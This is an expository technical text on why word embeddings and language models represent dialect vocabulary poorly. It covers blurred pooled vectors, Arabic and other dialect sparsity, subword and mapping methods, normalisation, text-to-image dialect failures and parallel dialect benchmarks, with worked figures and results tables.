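### Blurred vectors from pooled dialects

Pooling text from several dialects gives each dialect some influence on a word's vector, but that influence depends on how many of the word's occurrences the dialect supplies. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out how the meanings combine. They started from a simplified statistical model in which the topic of a text determines which words are likely to appear. In that model, a word's vector is, up to a fixed linear transformation, the average of its neighbours' vectors over all the places where the word occurs. If a share $\alpha$ of those places use one meaning and the remaining $1-\alpha$ use another, the average splits into two parts:

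$$v_w \approx \alpha\, v_{1} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors the word's two meanings would have had if someone had labeled each occurrence with its meaning and trained them as separate words.

Suppose that the two meanings have nothing in common, so that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular, and that both have length 1. If 95% of the occurrences use the first meaning, the pooled vector is $0.95\,v_1 + 0.05\,v_2$. Its length is $\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.951$, and its cosine similarities with the two meanings are

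$$\cos(v_w, v_1) = \frac{0.95}{0.951} \approx 0.999, \qquad \cos(v_w, v_2) = \frac{0.05}{0.951} \approx 0.053$$

Adding the second dialect turns the pooled vector by only three degrees, leaving it almost identical to the majority meaning and almost perpendicular to the minority one.

| Share of occurrences with the minority meaning | Cosine with majority meaning | Cosine with minority meaning |
|---|---|---|
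| 5% | 0.999 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.243 |
| 37% | 0.862 | 0.506 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

If a word's two meanings have perpendicular vectors, the minority meaning needs about 37% of the occurrences for the word's vector to reach a cosine of 0.5 with it. At equal shares, the word's vector lies halfway between the meanings and matches neither very well. Real meanings are seldom quite perpendicular, but some overlap hardly changes the result. If the two meanings have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, a 95 to 5 mixture has a cosine of about 0.35 with the minority meaning, so the dialect's own sentences add only about 0.05.

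Linear mixing is an idealisation. Arora and colleagues tested it by replacing both words in pairs of unrelated words with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, retraining, and comparing the new vector with the one their formula predicted. With ten pairs, the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.9. It fell to between 0.75 and 0.77 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary. For real words with several meanings, they could only check whether the word's vector lay close to some combination of its meanings, and for skip-gram the cosine was 0.73. The formula is therefore a fair approximation, and the figures of 0.999 and 0.053 are specific to the worked example.

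Arora and colleagues also showed that a program can often recover a word's separate meanings from its single vector. Meanings that contribute little to the vector are hard to recover because they look like noise. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) similarly found, using a large set of words whose meanings people had annotated in Wikipedia, that a single vector generally represented frequent meanings well and rare ones badly. They added that this weakness does no harm in applications that depend on frequent meanings. This is true for the average user, but a meaning that is rare in the corpus may be the everyday one for speakers of a dialect that the corpus barely includes.

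### A test of embeddings in five Arabic dialects

*DiaLex* (Abdul-Mageed, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2020) tested how well word embeddings of that period represented dialect vocabulary. Native speakers wrote 3,070 pairs of related words in Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Syrian and Tunisian Arabic, choosing common words that differ from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) where they could. The pairs cover six relations, including singular and plural, masculine and feminine, and opposites. One Egyptian pair is *ōḍa* and *iwaḍ* ("room" and "rooms"), where MSA has *ghurfa* and *ghuraf*.

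The researchers combined the pairs into 260,827 analogy questions of the form "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?" If the step from singular to plural is roughly the same for all nouns, the answer $d$ should lie near the point

$$t = v_b - v_a + v_c$$

They counted an answer as correct if $d$ was among the ten words closest to $t$. They also reported stricter scores, but these can reject near matches because Arabic attaches articles and possessives to words. For example, the closest word may be "for the princess" when the expected answer is "princess".

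They compared two large published sets of embeddings, which they describe as trained on about 5.8 billion words of MSA, with four CBOW models that they trained on tweets. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the stronger published set and two of the tweet models had a correct answer in their top ten. Both tweet models started from the same billion tweets. For one, the team did little more than remove links and hashtags. For the other, they also merged letters that writers often confuse, removed non-Arabic characters and dropped tweets of fewer than five words, which left 223 million tweets.

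| Dialect | CBOW trained on MSA | CBOW on tweets, light cleaning | CBOW on tweets, strict cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 10.8 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Egyptian | 9.0 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| Lebanese | 15.5 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Syrian | 6.2 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Tunisian | 10.8 | 8.5 | 12.1 |

Embeddings trained on strictly cleaned tweets scored higher than the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) embeddings in all five dialects. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues concluded that a model trained on large MSA data is "quite sub-optimal" for dialects. But embeddings trained on lightly cleaned tweets scored lower than the MSA embeddings in four of the five, so the contrast between MSA and dialect doesn't fully explain the difference. Cleaning alone raised the Egyptian score from 8.7% to 16.0%, an increase about as large as the gap between the MSA embeddings and the best tweet model. No model exceeded 18% in any dialect.

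A low score may also reflect missing words, bad vectors or both, because the researchers counted a question as wrong if any of its four words had no vector. If an embedding contained 60% of the test words and the gaps fell at random, even perfect vectors could score no higher than $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$.

Some results for the strictly cleaned tweet model separate the two causes. The model contained none of the Algerian comparative pairs, because that dialect often forms comparatives with two words and the model has vectors only for single words. It found the right answer for Egyptian plurals 61% of the time, so its vectors for those words must be fairly good, but it did so for Egyptian opposites 14% of the time.

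DiaLex shows that none of the six embeddings reliably represented common dialect words in 2020. It has no matching questions in MSA, so it can't show how much worse the embeddings are on dialect than on MSA.

### Vectors that depend on place

One solution to blurring is to give a word a different vector in each region. Training a separate embedding on each region's text would do this, but a region with little text would get poor vectors for every word, including those that it uses just as everyone else does. Bamman, Dyer and Smith (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Geographically Situated Language*, instead gave each word one shared vector and a small correction for each US state:

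$$v_{w,r} = v_w^{\text{main}} + \delta_{w,r}$$

For a tweet from state $r$, the model uses the sum of the shared vector and that state's correction in the skip-gram objective, and updates both. Tweets from every state change the shared vector, but only tweets from Massachusetts change the Massachusetts correction. A penalty on large values keeps the corrections small unless the tweets support larger ones.

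The team trained the model on 93 million tweets. In Kansas, the words closest to "wicked" included "evil", "pure" and "gods". In Massachusetts, where people say "wicked smart" to mean very smart, the closest words included "super", "ridiculously" and "insanely".

Bamman and colleagues tested their shared model by checking whether words like "city" and "football" were close to the right local names. They compared it with separate state models and with one that ignored place. "Seattle" was the 6th closest term to "city" in the shared model's Washington vectors, 32nd in a model trained only on tweets from Washington, and 188th in the model that ignored place. The shared model generally did best across all seven categories. However, the team tested mostly cities, sports teams and parks, because they lacked a large list of words like "wicked" whose meaning is known to vary. The results are therefore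 better evidence that the vectors contain local facts than that they capture dialect.

The penalty also weakens the correction most for dialects with little text in the corpus. When a region has few examples of a word, they provide little evidence to outweigh the penalty, so the word's vector for that region stays close to the shared one, which mostly reflects the majority meaning.

Corrections can also arise by chance. In *Freshman or Fresher?* (2015), Kulkarni, Perozzi and Skiena used the same kind of model, but they also repeatedly shuffled the region labels among the texts and retrained it to measure how far apart a word's regional vectors end up by chance. They accepted a difference only if it was large and fell outside the range that shuffling produced.

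Cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, measures how much a word's vectors differ between dialects. For "test", the distance between the US and Indian vectors was 0.57, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 when the dialect labels were shuffled. In the US a test is nearly always an exam, but in India it is often a five-day cricket match. In books, "theatre" differed by 0.61 between Britain and the US, and "schedule" by 0.52, because a British schedule can be an appendix to a legal document. "Hand" seemed to vary between some US states, but the variation was no larger than chance.

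Location is only a rough guide to dialect, however. "Buffalo" had a distinct vector in New York because it is a city there, and "main" differed in India partly because it is also the Hindi word for "I" written in Latin letters. Not everyone in Massachusetts says "wicked smart". The method also needs the location of each text, both in training and in use.

### One dialect word in an image prompt

Current systems take a word's surroundings into account, so they can in principle tell an exam from a cricket match without knowing where the writer lives. They can still fail on a single dialect word. Image and video generators make these failures easy to see, because the output shows which meaning the program used. In these programs, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a decoder produces an image or video from them.

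In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models on African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". They kept a pair only if two speakers of the dialect confirmed that both prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version was not ambiguous, which left 4,200 prompts.

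For each pair, the team compared both outputs with the standard prompt. The dialect loss is the percentage by which the score fell when the model received the dialect version:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{standard}} - \text{score}_{\text{dialect}}}{\text{score}_{\text{standard}}}$$

An automatic scorer rated all the outputs, and people rated a 5% sample. The raters judged the images against the standard prompt, so they didn't need to know the dialects. The table gives the loss for some of the models, based on the human ratings. Short prompts had at most about six words, and long ones had at least nine.

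| Model | Output | Loss on short prompts | Loss on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | video | 48% | 33% |
| DALL-E 2 | image | 39% | 18% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | image | 36% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | image | 32% | 18% |
| Cosmos-1 | video | 25% | 18% |
| gpt-image-1 | image | 22% | 9% |

Zhou and colleagues summarise the performance loss from one dialect word in a prompt as 32 to 48%. That range combines the drop in FLUX.1's automatic score with the drop in Wan 2.1's human ratings, both on short prompts, and several other models lost less. The newest model tested, gpt-image-1, released in April 2025, was among the least affected.

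A longer prompt helped every model, because the other words gave clues to the unfamiliar one, but longer prompts with several dialect words are harder. In a separate test on 100 Indian English prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's score fell by 37% with one dialect word and by 58% with two or three. Changing the grammar instead of the vocabulary had little effect. African American English (AAE) grammar reduced the scores of three models by at most 1.5%, perhaps because their encoders are not very sensitive to sentence structure.

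Text-to-image models make errors similar to those of the older embeddings. FLUX.1 failed to draw an eggplant when prompted with "brinjal", the Indian English word for it, as if it had no useful vector for the word. Given "a man driving his whip", the older model DALL-E Mini did not draw a car, which is what "whip" means in AAE, even though "driving" makes the meaning clear.

The training text helps explain why. Zhou and colleagues searched two large public collections, LAION-2B and mC4, as stand-ins for encoder training data that developers have not fully released. For dialect words with no other meaning in standard English, they counted how often each appeared compared with its standard equivalent. In LAION-2B the average dialect share was 37% for British English, 9% for AAE and 3% for Indian English. For words that also have a standard meaning, they labelled examples by hand. AAE words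 had their dialect meaning in 3% of uses in LAION-2B, and Indian, Chicano and Singaporean words in essentially none. These proportions are more lopsided than the 95 to 5 mixture above. British English had by far the smallest losses, often under 10%, while Indian and Chicano English usually had the largest. This correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it, because it covers only five dialects and relies on stand-ins for the real training data.

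A stronger clue comes from the repair that the team designed, because it changes only the text encoder. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\pi_0$, and train a second copy, $\pi$, to give each dialect prompt $p^d$ the vector that the frozen copy gives its standard equivalent $p^s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialect}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(\pi(p_i^d),\, \pi_0(p_i^s)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

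Training on this alone would teach the encoder that a whip is a car wherever the word appears. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second term for prompts $p^m$ that clearly use such a word in its standard sense, and trained the new encoder to leave their vectors where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(\pi(p_i^m),\, \pi_0(p_i^m)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

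A third term preserves how the encoder handles standard English in general. For each ordinary image caption, it compares the caption's vector with those of 1,024 reference images, turns the similarities into probabilities, and penalises the new encoder if its probabilities differ from the frozen copy's.

The table shows Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores after this repair and after other attempted fixes. All scores are automatic, with a maximum of 100.

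| Version | Dialect prompts | General standard captions | Standard prompts with ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 translates every prompt first | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Decoder trained to prefer the standard prompt's images | 63.5 | 63.9 | 50.3 |
| Encoder trained with the dialect term only | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
| Encoder trained with all three terms | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

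The original model scored 77.9 on the standard versions of the dialect prompts, so the full repair removed nearly all of the gap. The dialect term alone did equally well on dialect, but it lowered scores on ambiguous words in standard prompts by 26.5 points. This is concept shift in a single word, where training on only one dialect's meaning damages the other's. The term for ambiguous words recovered most of that loss because it gave the encoder examples of both uses, so the encoder could learn to distinguish them by the surrounding words. The repair also raised dialect scores by more than 20 points on two larger models, Stable Diffusion XL and Wan 2.1.

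GPT-5 can often translate a single dialect sentence accurately, but translation helped less than this would suggest. A working system can't reliably tell which prompts are in dialect, so it has to rewrite them all, and some rewrites introduce errors. One language model turned *matha*, an Indian English word for a monastery, into "math". Another prompt describing someone "feeling blur", which means confused in Singapore, became a request for "a blurry guy".

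The repair took less than an hour on one graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The small loss in performance on general standard English is less certain than the gain on dialect, because the team measured it on only 50 captions. The method also requires someone to list the dialect words, write matching prompts and have speakers check them, and the training does not directly teach the encoder any word missing from the list.

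## How does spreading vocabulary across many dialects make learning harder?

Embeddings can represent a dialect badly even when the training corpus contains plenty of it. Skip-gram learns a word from the sentences that contain it, and speakers of different dialects often use different words, or different spellings of one word, for the same thing. So a fixed amount of text contains fewer examples of each form, a problem researchers call sparsity.

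### Many forms for one meaning

Erdmann, Zalmout and Habash (2018), in *Addressing Noise in Multidialectal Word Embeddings*, give three everyday examples from Arabic.

| Meaning | Rabat | Cairo | Beirut | Doha | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | *matisha* | *quta* | *banadura* | *tamatim* | *tamatim* |
| table | *tabla* | *tarabeza* | *tawla* | *tawla* | *ma'ida* |
| delicious | *ldid* | *helw* | *tayyib* | *ladhidh* | *ladhidh* |

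A thousand Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) sentences about tomatoes contain about a thousand examples of *tamatim*. If the thousand sentences were split equally among the five varieties, they would contain about 400 examples of *tamatim* and 200 each of *matisha*, *quta* and *banadura*.

Spelling variation further divides the training examples for each word. The word for "heart" is *qalb* in MSA, but people in Beirut pronounce its first consonant as a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh". Some of them write the letter for that sound, and others keep the *q*. A single dialect word can have more than 25 spellings, according to *The Arabic Generality Score* (Shaban and Habash, 2025). *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (Inoue, Khalifa and Habash, 2021) reports more than 20 in extreme cases.

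Dialects have many words for the same meaning, even without counting spelling variants. Shaban and Habash used a lexicon that gives the words for 1,045 concepts in 25 Arab cities, all in one consistent spelling. It has 47,466 entries, or about 45 per concept and 1.8 per concept in each city. Many of those 45 are the same word recorded in several cities.

### How many examples each form gets

Erdmann and colleagues measured sparsity as the average number of examples per word form, calculated by dividing the number of tokens in a corpus by the number of types. This ratio rises as a corpus grows, so they compared corpora of 13 million words each.

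| Corpus | Tokens per type | Approximate number of types | Tokens whose type occurs fewer than 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 20 | 650,000 | 6% |
| Levantine Arabic | 19 | 680,000 | 6% |
| MSA | 68 | 190,000 | 2% |
| English | 128 | 100,000 | 1% |

The gap between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and English comes from Arabic grammar, which gives a noun or verb many written forms. Erdmann and colleagues attribute the further gap between MSA and the dialects to unstandardised spelling and variation among dialects.

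Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the type of text. The dialect corpora came from forums, comments, blogs, subtitles and tweets, while the MSA and English sentences came from a corpus built for machine translation. Informal typing produces typos and stretched words in any language. But each dialect corpus covers only one region, so the Egyptian count leaves out forms found only in other Arabic dialects.

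The last column shows the effect of dropping words that occur fewer than five times, as word2vec does by default. In Egyptian, this removes 6% of the 13 million tokens, or 780,000. Each dropped type occurs at most four times, so at least 195,000 types get no vector, about as many as the MSA corpus contains in total.

Raising the minimum count can remove a common concept from the vocabulary altogether. Suppose a corpus mentions tomatoes 1,200 times, through 20 equally common forms, so each form has 60 examples. With a minimum count of 50, all 20 forms get a vector. With a minimum of 100, none does, although a single form with all 1,200 mentions would.

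In practice, some forms are more common than others. If the second most common form appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the most common form gets 334 of the 1,200 mentions and the sixth gets 56. A cut-off of 100 mentions then keeps three forms, which cover 51% of the mentions, and a cut-off of 50 keeps six, which cover 68%. The forms that are kept are likely to come from the dialects that supply the most text.

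Lowering the cut-off does not solve the problem, because vectors learned from few examples are noisy. Skip-gram can at best reproduce the share of a word's neighbours that each other word makes up. Suppose that "salad" appears near 10% of all mentions of tomatoes. The standard error of that share, estimated from $n$ mentions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

This is 0.9 percentage points with 1,200 mentions and 3.9 with 60. The word for "salad" may also have several spellings, which leaves even fewer mentions of each. In the tweets that Abdul-Mageed and colleagues used for DiaLex, raising the minimum count from 50 to 100 cut the vocabulary from 536,846 words to 202,690, but the top-ten scores rose in four of the five dialects.

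### Sharing evidence between spellings

FastText learns vectors for pieces of words, so words with similar spellings share evidence. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which splits each word into character n-grams, all its sequences of $n$ neighbouring characters. With # marking the start and end of a word, the three-character pieces of "where" are #wh, whe, her, ere and re#. The marks distinguish the word "her" (#her#) from the "her" inside "where". FastText normally uses pieces of three to six characters, plus the whole word.

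A word's vector is the sum of the vectors $z_g$ of its pieces, where $G_w$ is the set of pieces in the word $w$:

$$v_w = \sum_{g \in G_w} z_g$$

The rest of skip-gram stays the same, but each training step on a word now changes the vectors of its pieces, which also changes the vector of every other word that contains any of them. A spelling with three examples can therefore benefit from the hundreds of examples of a similar spelling.

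The benefit depends on how many pieces the two spellings share. Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels, so "heart" is *qlb* or, with the glottal stop, *'lb*. Of the six pieces of *qlb* that are three or more characters long, only lb# also occurs in *'lb*. Erdmann and colleagues set the minimum length to two because many Arabic prefixes and suffixes are a single letter. That gives *qlb* ten pieces, three of which also occur in *'lb* (lb, b# and lb#).

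FastText helps much less when dialects use different words for the same thing. *Matisha*, *quta* and *banadura* all mean "tomato" but share only their last letter, which many unrelated Arabic nouns also end in.

Bojanowski and colleagues tested fastText by comparing the cosine similarity of word pairs with people's ratings of how alike the words were. They trained the models on Wikipedia in each language. The rank correlation rose from 0.51 with plain skip-gram to 0.55 with fastText on Arabic words, from 0.61 to 0.70 on one German set, and from 0.43 to 0.47 on rare English words. It fell slightly on common English words, from 0.72 to 0.71, because these already had enough examples. FastText also beat CBOW at every corpus size tested on the German and rare-word sets, starting from 1% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia mostly uses standard spelling, so these results concern rare and inflected words more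 than competing spellings.

Luxembourgish is a more direct test because it has an official spelling that many people never learned well. In *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments*, Lutgen, Plum and Purschke (2026) trained fastText on about 1.42 million comments from a news site. They grouped words that had similar vectors and shared many character pieces. The method put *Zäit*, *Zeit*, *Zait*, *Zéit* and *Zaït*, all meaning "time", in one group without using a list of variants.

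The word vectors did not always group different spellings of a word together. The standard words *dat* ("this") and *wat* ("which") formed one group, and their misspellings *dad* and *wad* formed another. The vectors reflected spelling habits as well as meaning, perhaps because people who write *dad* also write *wad*. The groups also contained related words that are not interchangeable, such as *méi* ("more") and *manner* ("less").

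### One joint model or several mapped ones

Developers with text in several dialects can train one model on all of it. Every dialect then contributes examples of the words that all of them share, but a word whose meaning differs between dialects gets a single vector that blends those meanings.

They can instead train a separate model for each dialect and then align the results. Separately trained vectors are not comparable, because each model starts from arbitrary numbers and ends with its own arrangement of the space. To align Maghrebi (North African) Arabic with Levantine, a program takes a small dictionary of word pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ and looks for the matrix $W$ that brings each Maghrebi word closest to its Levantine partner:

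$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W v_{a_i} - v_{b_i} \rVert^2$$

If the mapping $W$ can only rotate or reflect the space, the distances among the Maghrebi words do not change. $W$ also moves words outside the dictionary, which should land near their translations if words in the two dialects have similar neighbours. Each dialect still has its own vector for a shared word, learned only from that dialect's text.

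Erdmann and colleagues compared the two approaches on Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi Arabic. They had between 1.1 and 1.7 million sentences for each dialect, about a 200th of the size of a standard collection of MSA news. They also changed fastText in two ways. They joined two sets of vectors, one trained on a word's immediate neighbours, which captures more about grammar, and one trained on the five words either side, which captures more about meaning. They also made 15 copies of every sentence and treated different word sequences as phrases in different copies, so that each sentence supplied more contexts.

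Their test was dictionary induction, in which a program looks for a word's translation among the nearest vectors in another dialect. They extracted the answer key automatically from 2,000 sentences in a travel phrase collection translated into each dialect. Three annotators checked 400 of the Levantine–Egyptian pairs and accepted 89%, so a few apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. The main score, recall at 5, measures how many of a word's listed translations are among the five nearest vectors, scaled so that a perfect program scores 100.

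The table also includes a baseline that simply returns the same word, which is correct when the two dialects share it.

| From and to | Same word | Mapped, plain fastText | Mapped, improved | Joint, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi to Levantine | 24.9 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 26.2 |
| Maghrebi to Gulf | 30.4 | 36.9 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| Maghrebi to Egyptian | 30.7 | 34.5 | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| Egyptian to Gulf | 40.9 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
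| Levantine to Gulf | 33.6 | 37.8 | 46.4 | 31.8 |
| Levantine to Egyptian | 33.0 | 27.6 | 42.3 | 36.5 |

The mapped models had higher recall than the joint model for every pair. The gap was largest from Maghrebi to Levantine, where the mapped models' recall was 51.1 and the joint model's was 26.2. In three of the six pairs, the joint model scored below the program that just copied the word. This is partly because the joint model has only one vector for a word that several dialects use, so the word is always its own nearest neighbour. The joint model's scores therefore correlated strongly with the similarity of the two dialects (0.86), and the mapped models' scores much less (0.24).

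The changes to fastText helped rare words most. From Levantine to Egyptian, they raised recall by 14.7 points when every word counted equally, but by only 2.1 points when common words counted more. This is what one would expect if sparsity was limiting the plain model.

The comparison favours mapping in one respect, because the mapped models had a dictionary and the joint model did not. The dictionary came from the same travel collection as the test, so it contained many of the test words. On words outside the dictionary, the joint model typically did slightly better on recall at 5. Erdmann and colleagues suggest that it learned better vectors for rare, unambiguous words that several dialects share, because it could use all the dialects' text. In all six pairs, it also beat the one successful method that mapped without a dictionary. Erdmann and colleagues propose using both approaches, with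 the joint model handling rare shared words that the dictionary lacks.

*How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (Wickramasinghe and de Silva, 2025) compared mapped embeddings with those from multilingual models, which learn from many languages at once, and with methods that combine the two. The traditional mapped embeddings did worst in most cases. The combined methods usually did best, but multilingual embeddings sometimes did better, especially for languages with little text. The paper also found that dictionary induction does not always measure how well two spaces are aligned. Its tests covered separate languages, which share fewer words than dialects do.

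### How much vocabulary dialects share

A joint model can pool evidence only for words that the dialects have in common. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (2026), a dataset of abusive posts in Standard Bangla and three regional varieties, measures the overlap between two varieties as the number of word forms they share divided by the number that occur in either. The overlap is 0.56 between the dialects of Sylhet and Barishal and 0.37 between Standard Bangla and the dialect of Chattagram. If the two vocabularies in each pair are the same size, each variety shares about 72% of its word forms with the other in the first pair and about 54% in the second.

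These figures describe the dataset, not the dialects as a whole. Two small samples of the same dialect would also differ, because each would miss words that the other contained. Subject matter affects the result too. *Bulbul* (2026), a collection for Arabic speech recognition, compares countries by how similar their word frequencies are, giving more weight to distinctive words. Saudi Arabia and Yemen were the most similar, at 0.57. Syrian and Palestinian Arabic scored low, although both are Levantine. The researchers think this is probably because the recordings covered different topics.

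Shaban and Habash controlled for topic by using the same sentences translated into MSA and the dialects of five cities. They scored each word from 0 to 1 by how widely it, or a close relative, occurs across the varieties. The score allows for different spellings of the same underlying word, such as the two forms of "heart". In the Doha dialect, more than 43% of words scored above 0.5. MSA had the largest share of words specific to one variety, about 39%, partly because its translations were longer and more formal. A model of one dialect may therefore benefit more from text in other dialects than from the same amount of MSA text.

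### Merging the spellings

Spelling normalisation reduces sparsity by rewriting different spellings of a word as one before training. CODA, a convention for Arabic dialects, spells "heart" as *qlb* in Beirut as well as in MSA, but does not replace *banadura* with *tamatim*. If the 20 forms in the earlier example were four words with five spellings each, perfect normalisation would leave four forms with 300 examples each, enough to meet a cut-off of 100. It would not combine the four words.

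Much of the work of normalizing dialectal text involves small changes. In *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization*, the most common edits to 2,000 sentences from Cairo were removing a space (1,166 times) and simplifying one form of the letter *alif* (608 times). A program could make the second change with a simple rule. Other edits depend on the dialect, and giving the models each sentence's dialect improved results in all five cities.

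Large language models can also normalise text. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite Greek dialect proverbs in standard Greek. Raters preferred its output about 90% of the time when the system combined rules about word forms with three worked examples in the prompt.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a small normalisation model is most accurate on each language when it learns a few languages together, and that its accuracy declines steadily as more are added. Similar interference can occur between varieties in pretrained Arabic models. Pooling can still help when dialects are closely related. Litschko, Plank and Frassinelli (2026), in *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects*, trained a simple classifier to match standard German words with their dialect spellings. Its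 average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 when trained on five dialects together and between 0.63 and 0.75 when trained on one.

They also used the resulting dictionaries to improve keyword search by adding a word's dialect spellings to each query that contained it. This raised the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results by about a quarter on average, and by half for Rhine Franconian. They tested only queries whose relevant documents spelled the keywords differently, so the gain would be smaller in ordinary use.

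Normalisation also discards information. Spelling can show where a writer comes from, and a system that has to reply in dialect needs to learn the forms people use.

### Does sparsity persist in current language models?

Current models split unfamiliar words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so the counts from 2018 do not apply to them directly. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 pieces for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o, far fewer than the 650,000 distinct word forms in 13 million words of Egyptian. A common word such as "doing" may be one piece, while "doin" becomes "do" and "in". The model then has to learn that these two pieces together mean the same as "doing".

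Current models also have far more text to learn from. The FineWeb2 collection contains 350 million words of Egyptian Arabic, 27 times as many as the Egyptian corpus of 2018. At the same rate, a form that occurred 60 times in the older corpus would occur about 1,600 times in FineWeb2, which is plenty for the common words of a large dialect. Larger collections help little with dialects that have hardly any text on the web, and rare spellings remain rare because a growing corpus keeps adding new forms.

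More text seems to help with new words and meanings more than with new spellings. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, altered English Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, fine-tuned BERT on the altered text, and tested whether it could fill in missing words. In one version they swapped similar consonants, so that "boots" became "poodz". In another they replaced words with their opposites, and in a third with narrower terms, such as "buskin" for "boot". The table gives the percentage of missing pieces that BERT predicted correctly.

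| Sentences used for fine-tuning | Consonants swapped | Words replaced by opposites | Words replaced by narrower terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 264 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2,641 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 9.5 |
| 26,415 | 18.8 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

On unaltered text, BERT scored 58.8% without fine-tuning. The last tenfold increase in data added only 3.5 points for swapped consonants, but 10.5 for opposites and 20.1 for narrower terms. BERT receives "poodz" as the pieces "p", "ood" and "z", and nothing in its input shows that these letters resemble "boots". Learning new words and meanings differs because the model can attach a new use to pieces it has already learned.

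BERT is much smaller than current language models, and each figure comes from a single training run. The test may also understate how hard real dialect is to learn, because the researchers altered the text by fixed rules. "Boots" always became "poodz", whereas a real dialect word may have 20 spellings.

Larger models have trouble with spelling too. In *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) collected Bavarian spellings of German words from the Bavarian Wikipedia, which encourages contributors to spell as they like. For each German word with at least one direct match, native speakers found an average of 2.61 spellings. This is a low estimate because they checked only the ten most similar Bavarian words for each German word and left out different words with the same meaning.

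The team asked nine open models to translate 10,775 Bavarian words into standard German. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, was right 58.6% of the time. Accuracy was lower for words whose Bavarian spelling differed more from the German. Gemma translated *Vameahrung* ("proliferation", German *Vermehrung*) as *Wanderung*, which means "hike". Adding a short passage containing the word helped most models a little.

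Sparsity therefore still affects these models, though less severely, because they have more trouble interpreting spellings that are rare in their training data. The nine models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which were probably trained on far more informal writing, and a word in a message usually comes with more context than a single word in a test.

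## How much accuracy do current language models lose on dialect text?

In most recent tests, language models score about 3 to 7 percentage points lower on average when researchers ask the same questions in dialect rather than in the standard variety. The loss is near zero for some combinations of model and dialect and above 10 points for others, partly because studies differ in how they build their tests and report results.

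### Writing the same question twice

A parallel benchmark contains every test item in both standard and dialect form, with the same meaning and right answer. If a model scores lower on the dialect items, the wording is the likely cause. Collections of existing dialect data seldom allow this comparison. In *DIALECTBENCH*, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) gathered test sets for 281 language varieties in ten tasks, and warn that the sets differ in quality, size and subject matter, so a low score on one variety may only mean that its test was harder.

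Researchers usually take an existing test in the standard variety and rewrite its questions by rule, by hand or with a language model. The 2022 program VALUE rewrites the questions of GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, in AAE, and *DiaLLM* (2026) uses it as one of its three tests. VALUE's successor, Multi-VALUE, covers 50 varieties of English with rules from an atlas of English grammar. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying".

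With rules, a researcher can add one grammatical feature at a time and measure how much accuracy a model loses. But rules change little vocabulary or idiom, and they apply a change wherever the grammar permits, whether or not a speaker would make it. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rule-based tool Multi-VALUE produces "All social mediums applications containing chat features are softwares" as African American English. *EnDive*'s own version is "All social media apps with chat features, they software." Gupta and colleagues chose the example to show the strength of their method, but it is real Multi-VALUE output.

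Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of AAE to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems for the ReDial benchmark, presented in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. Other people checked that the results sounded natural and kept every fact. The writers changed phrasing as well as grammar, for example replacing "encode" with "wrap it up". Models lost less accuracy when the team instead inserted AAE grammar into the same problems by rule than they did on the human versions, even with as many features as the rules allowed.

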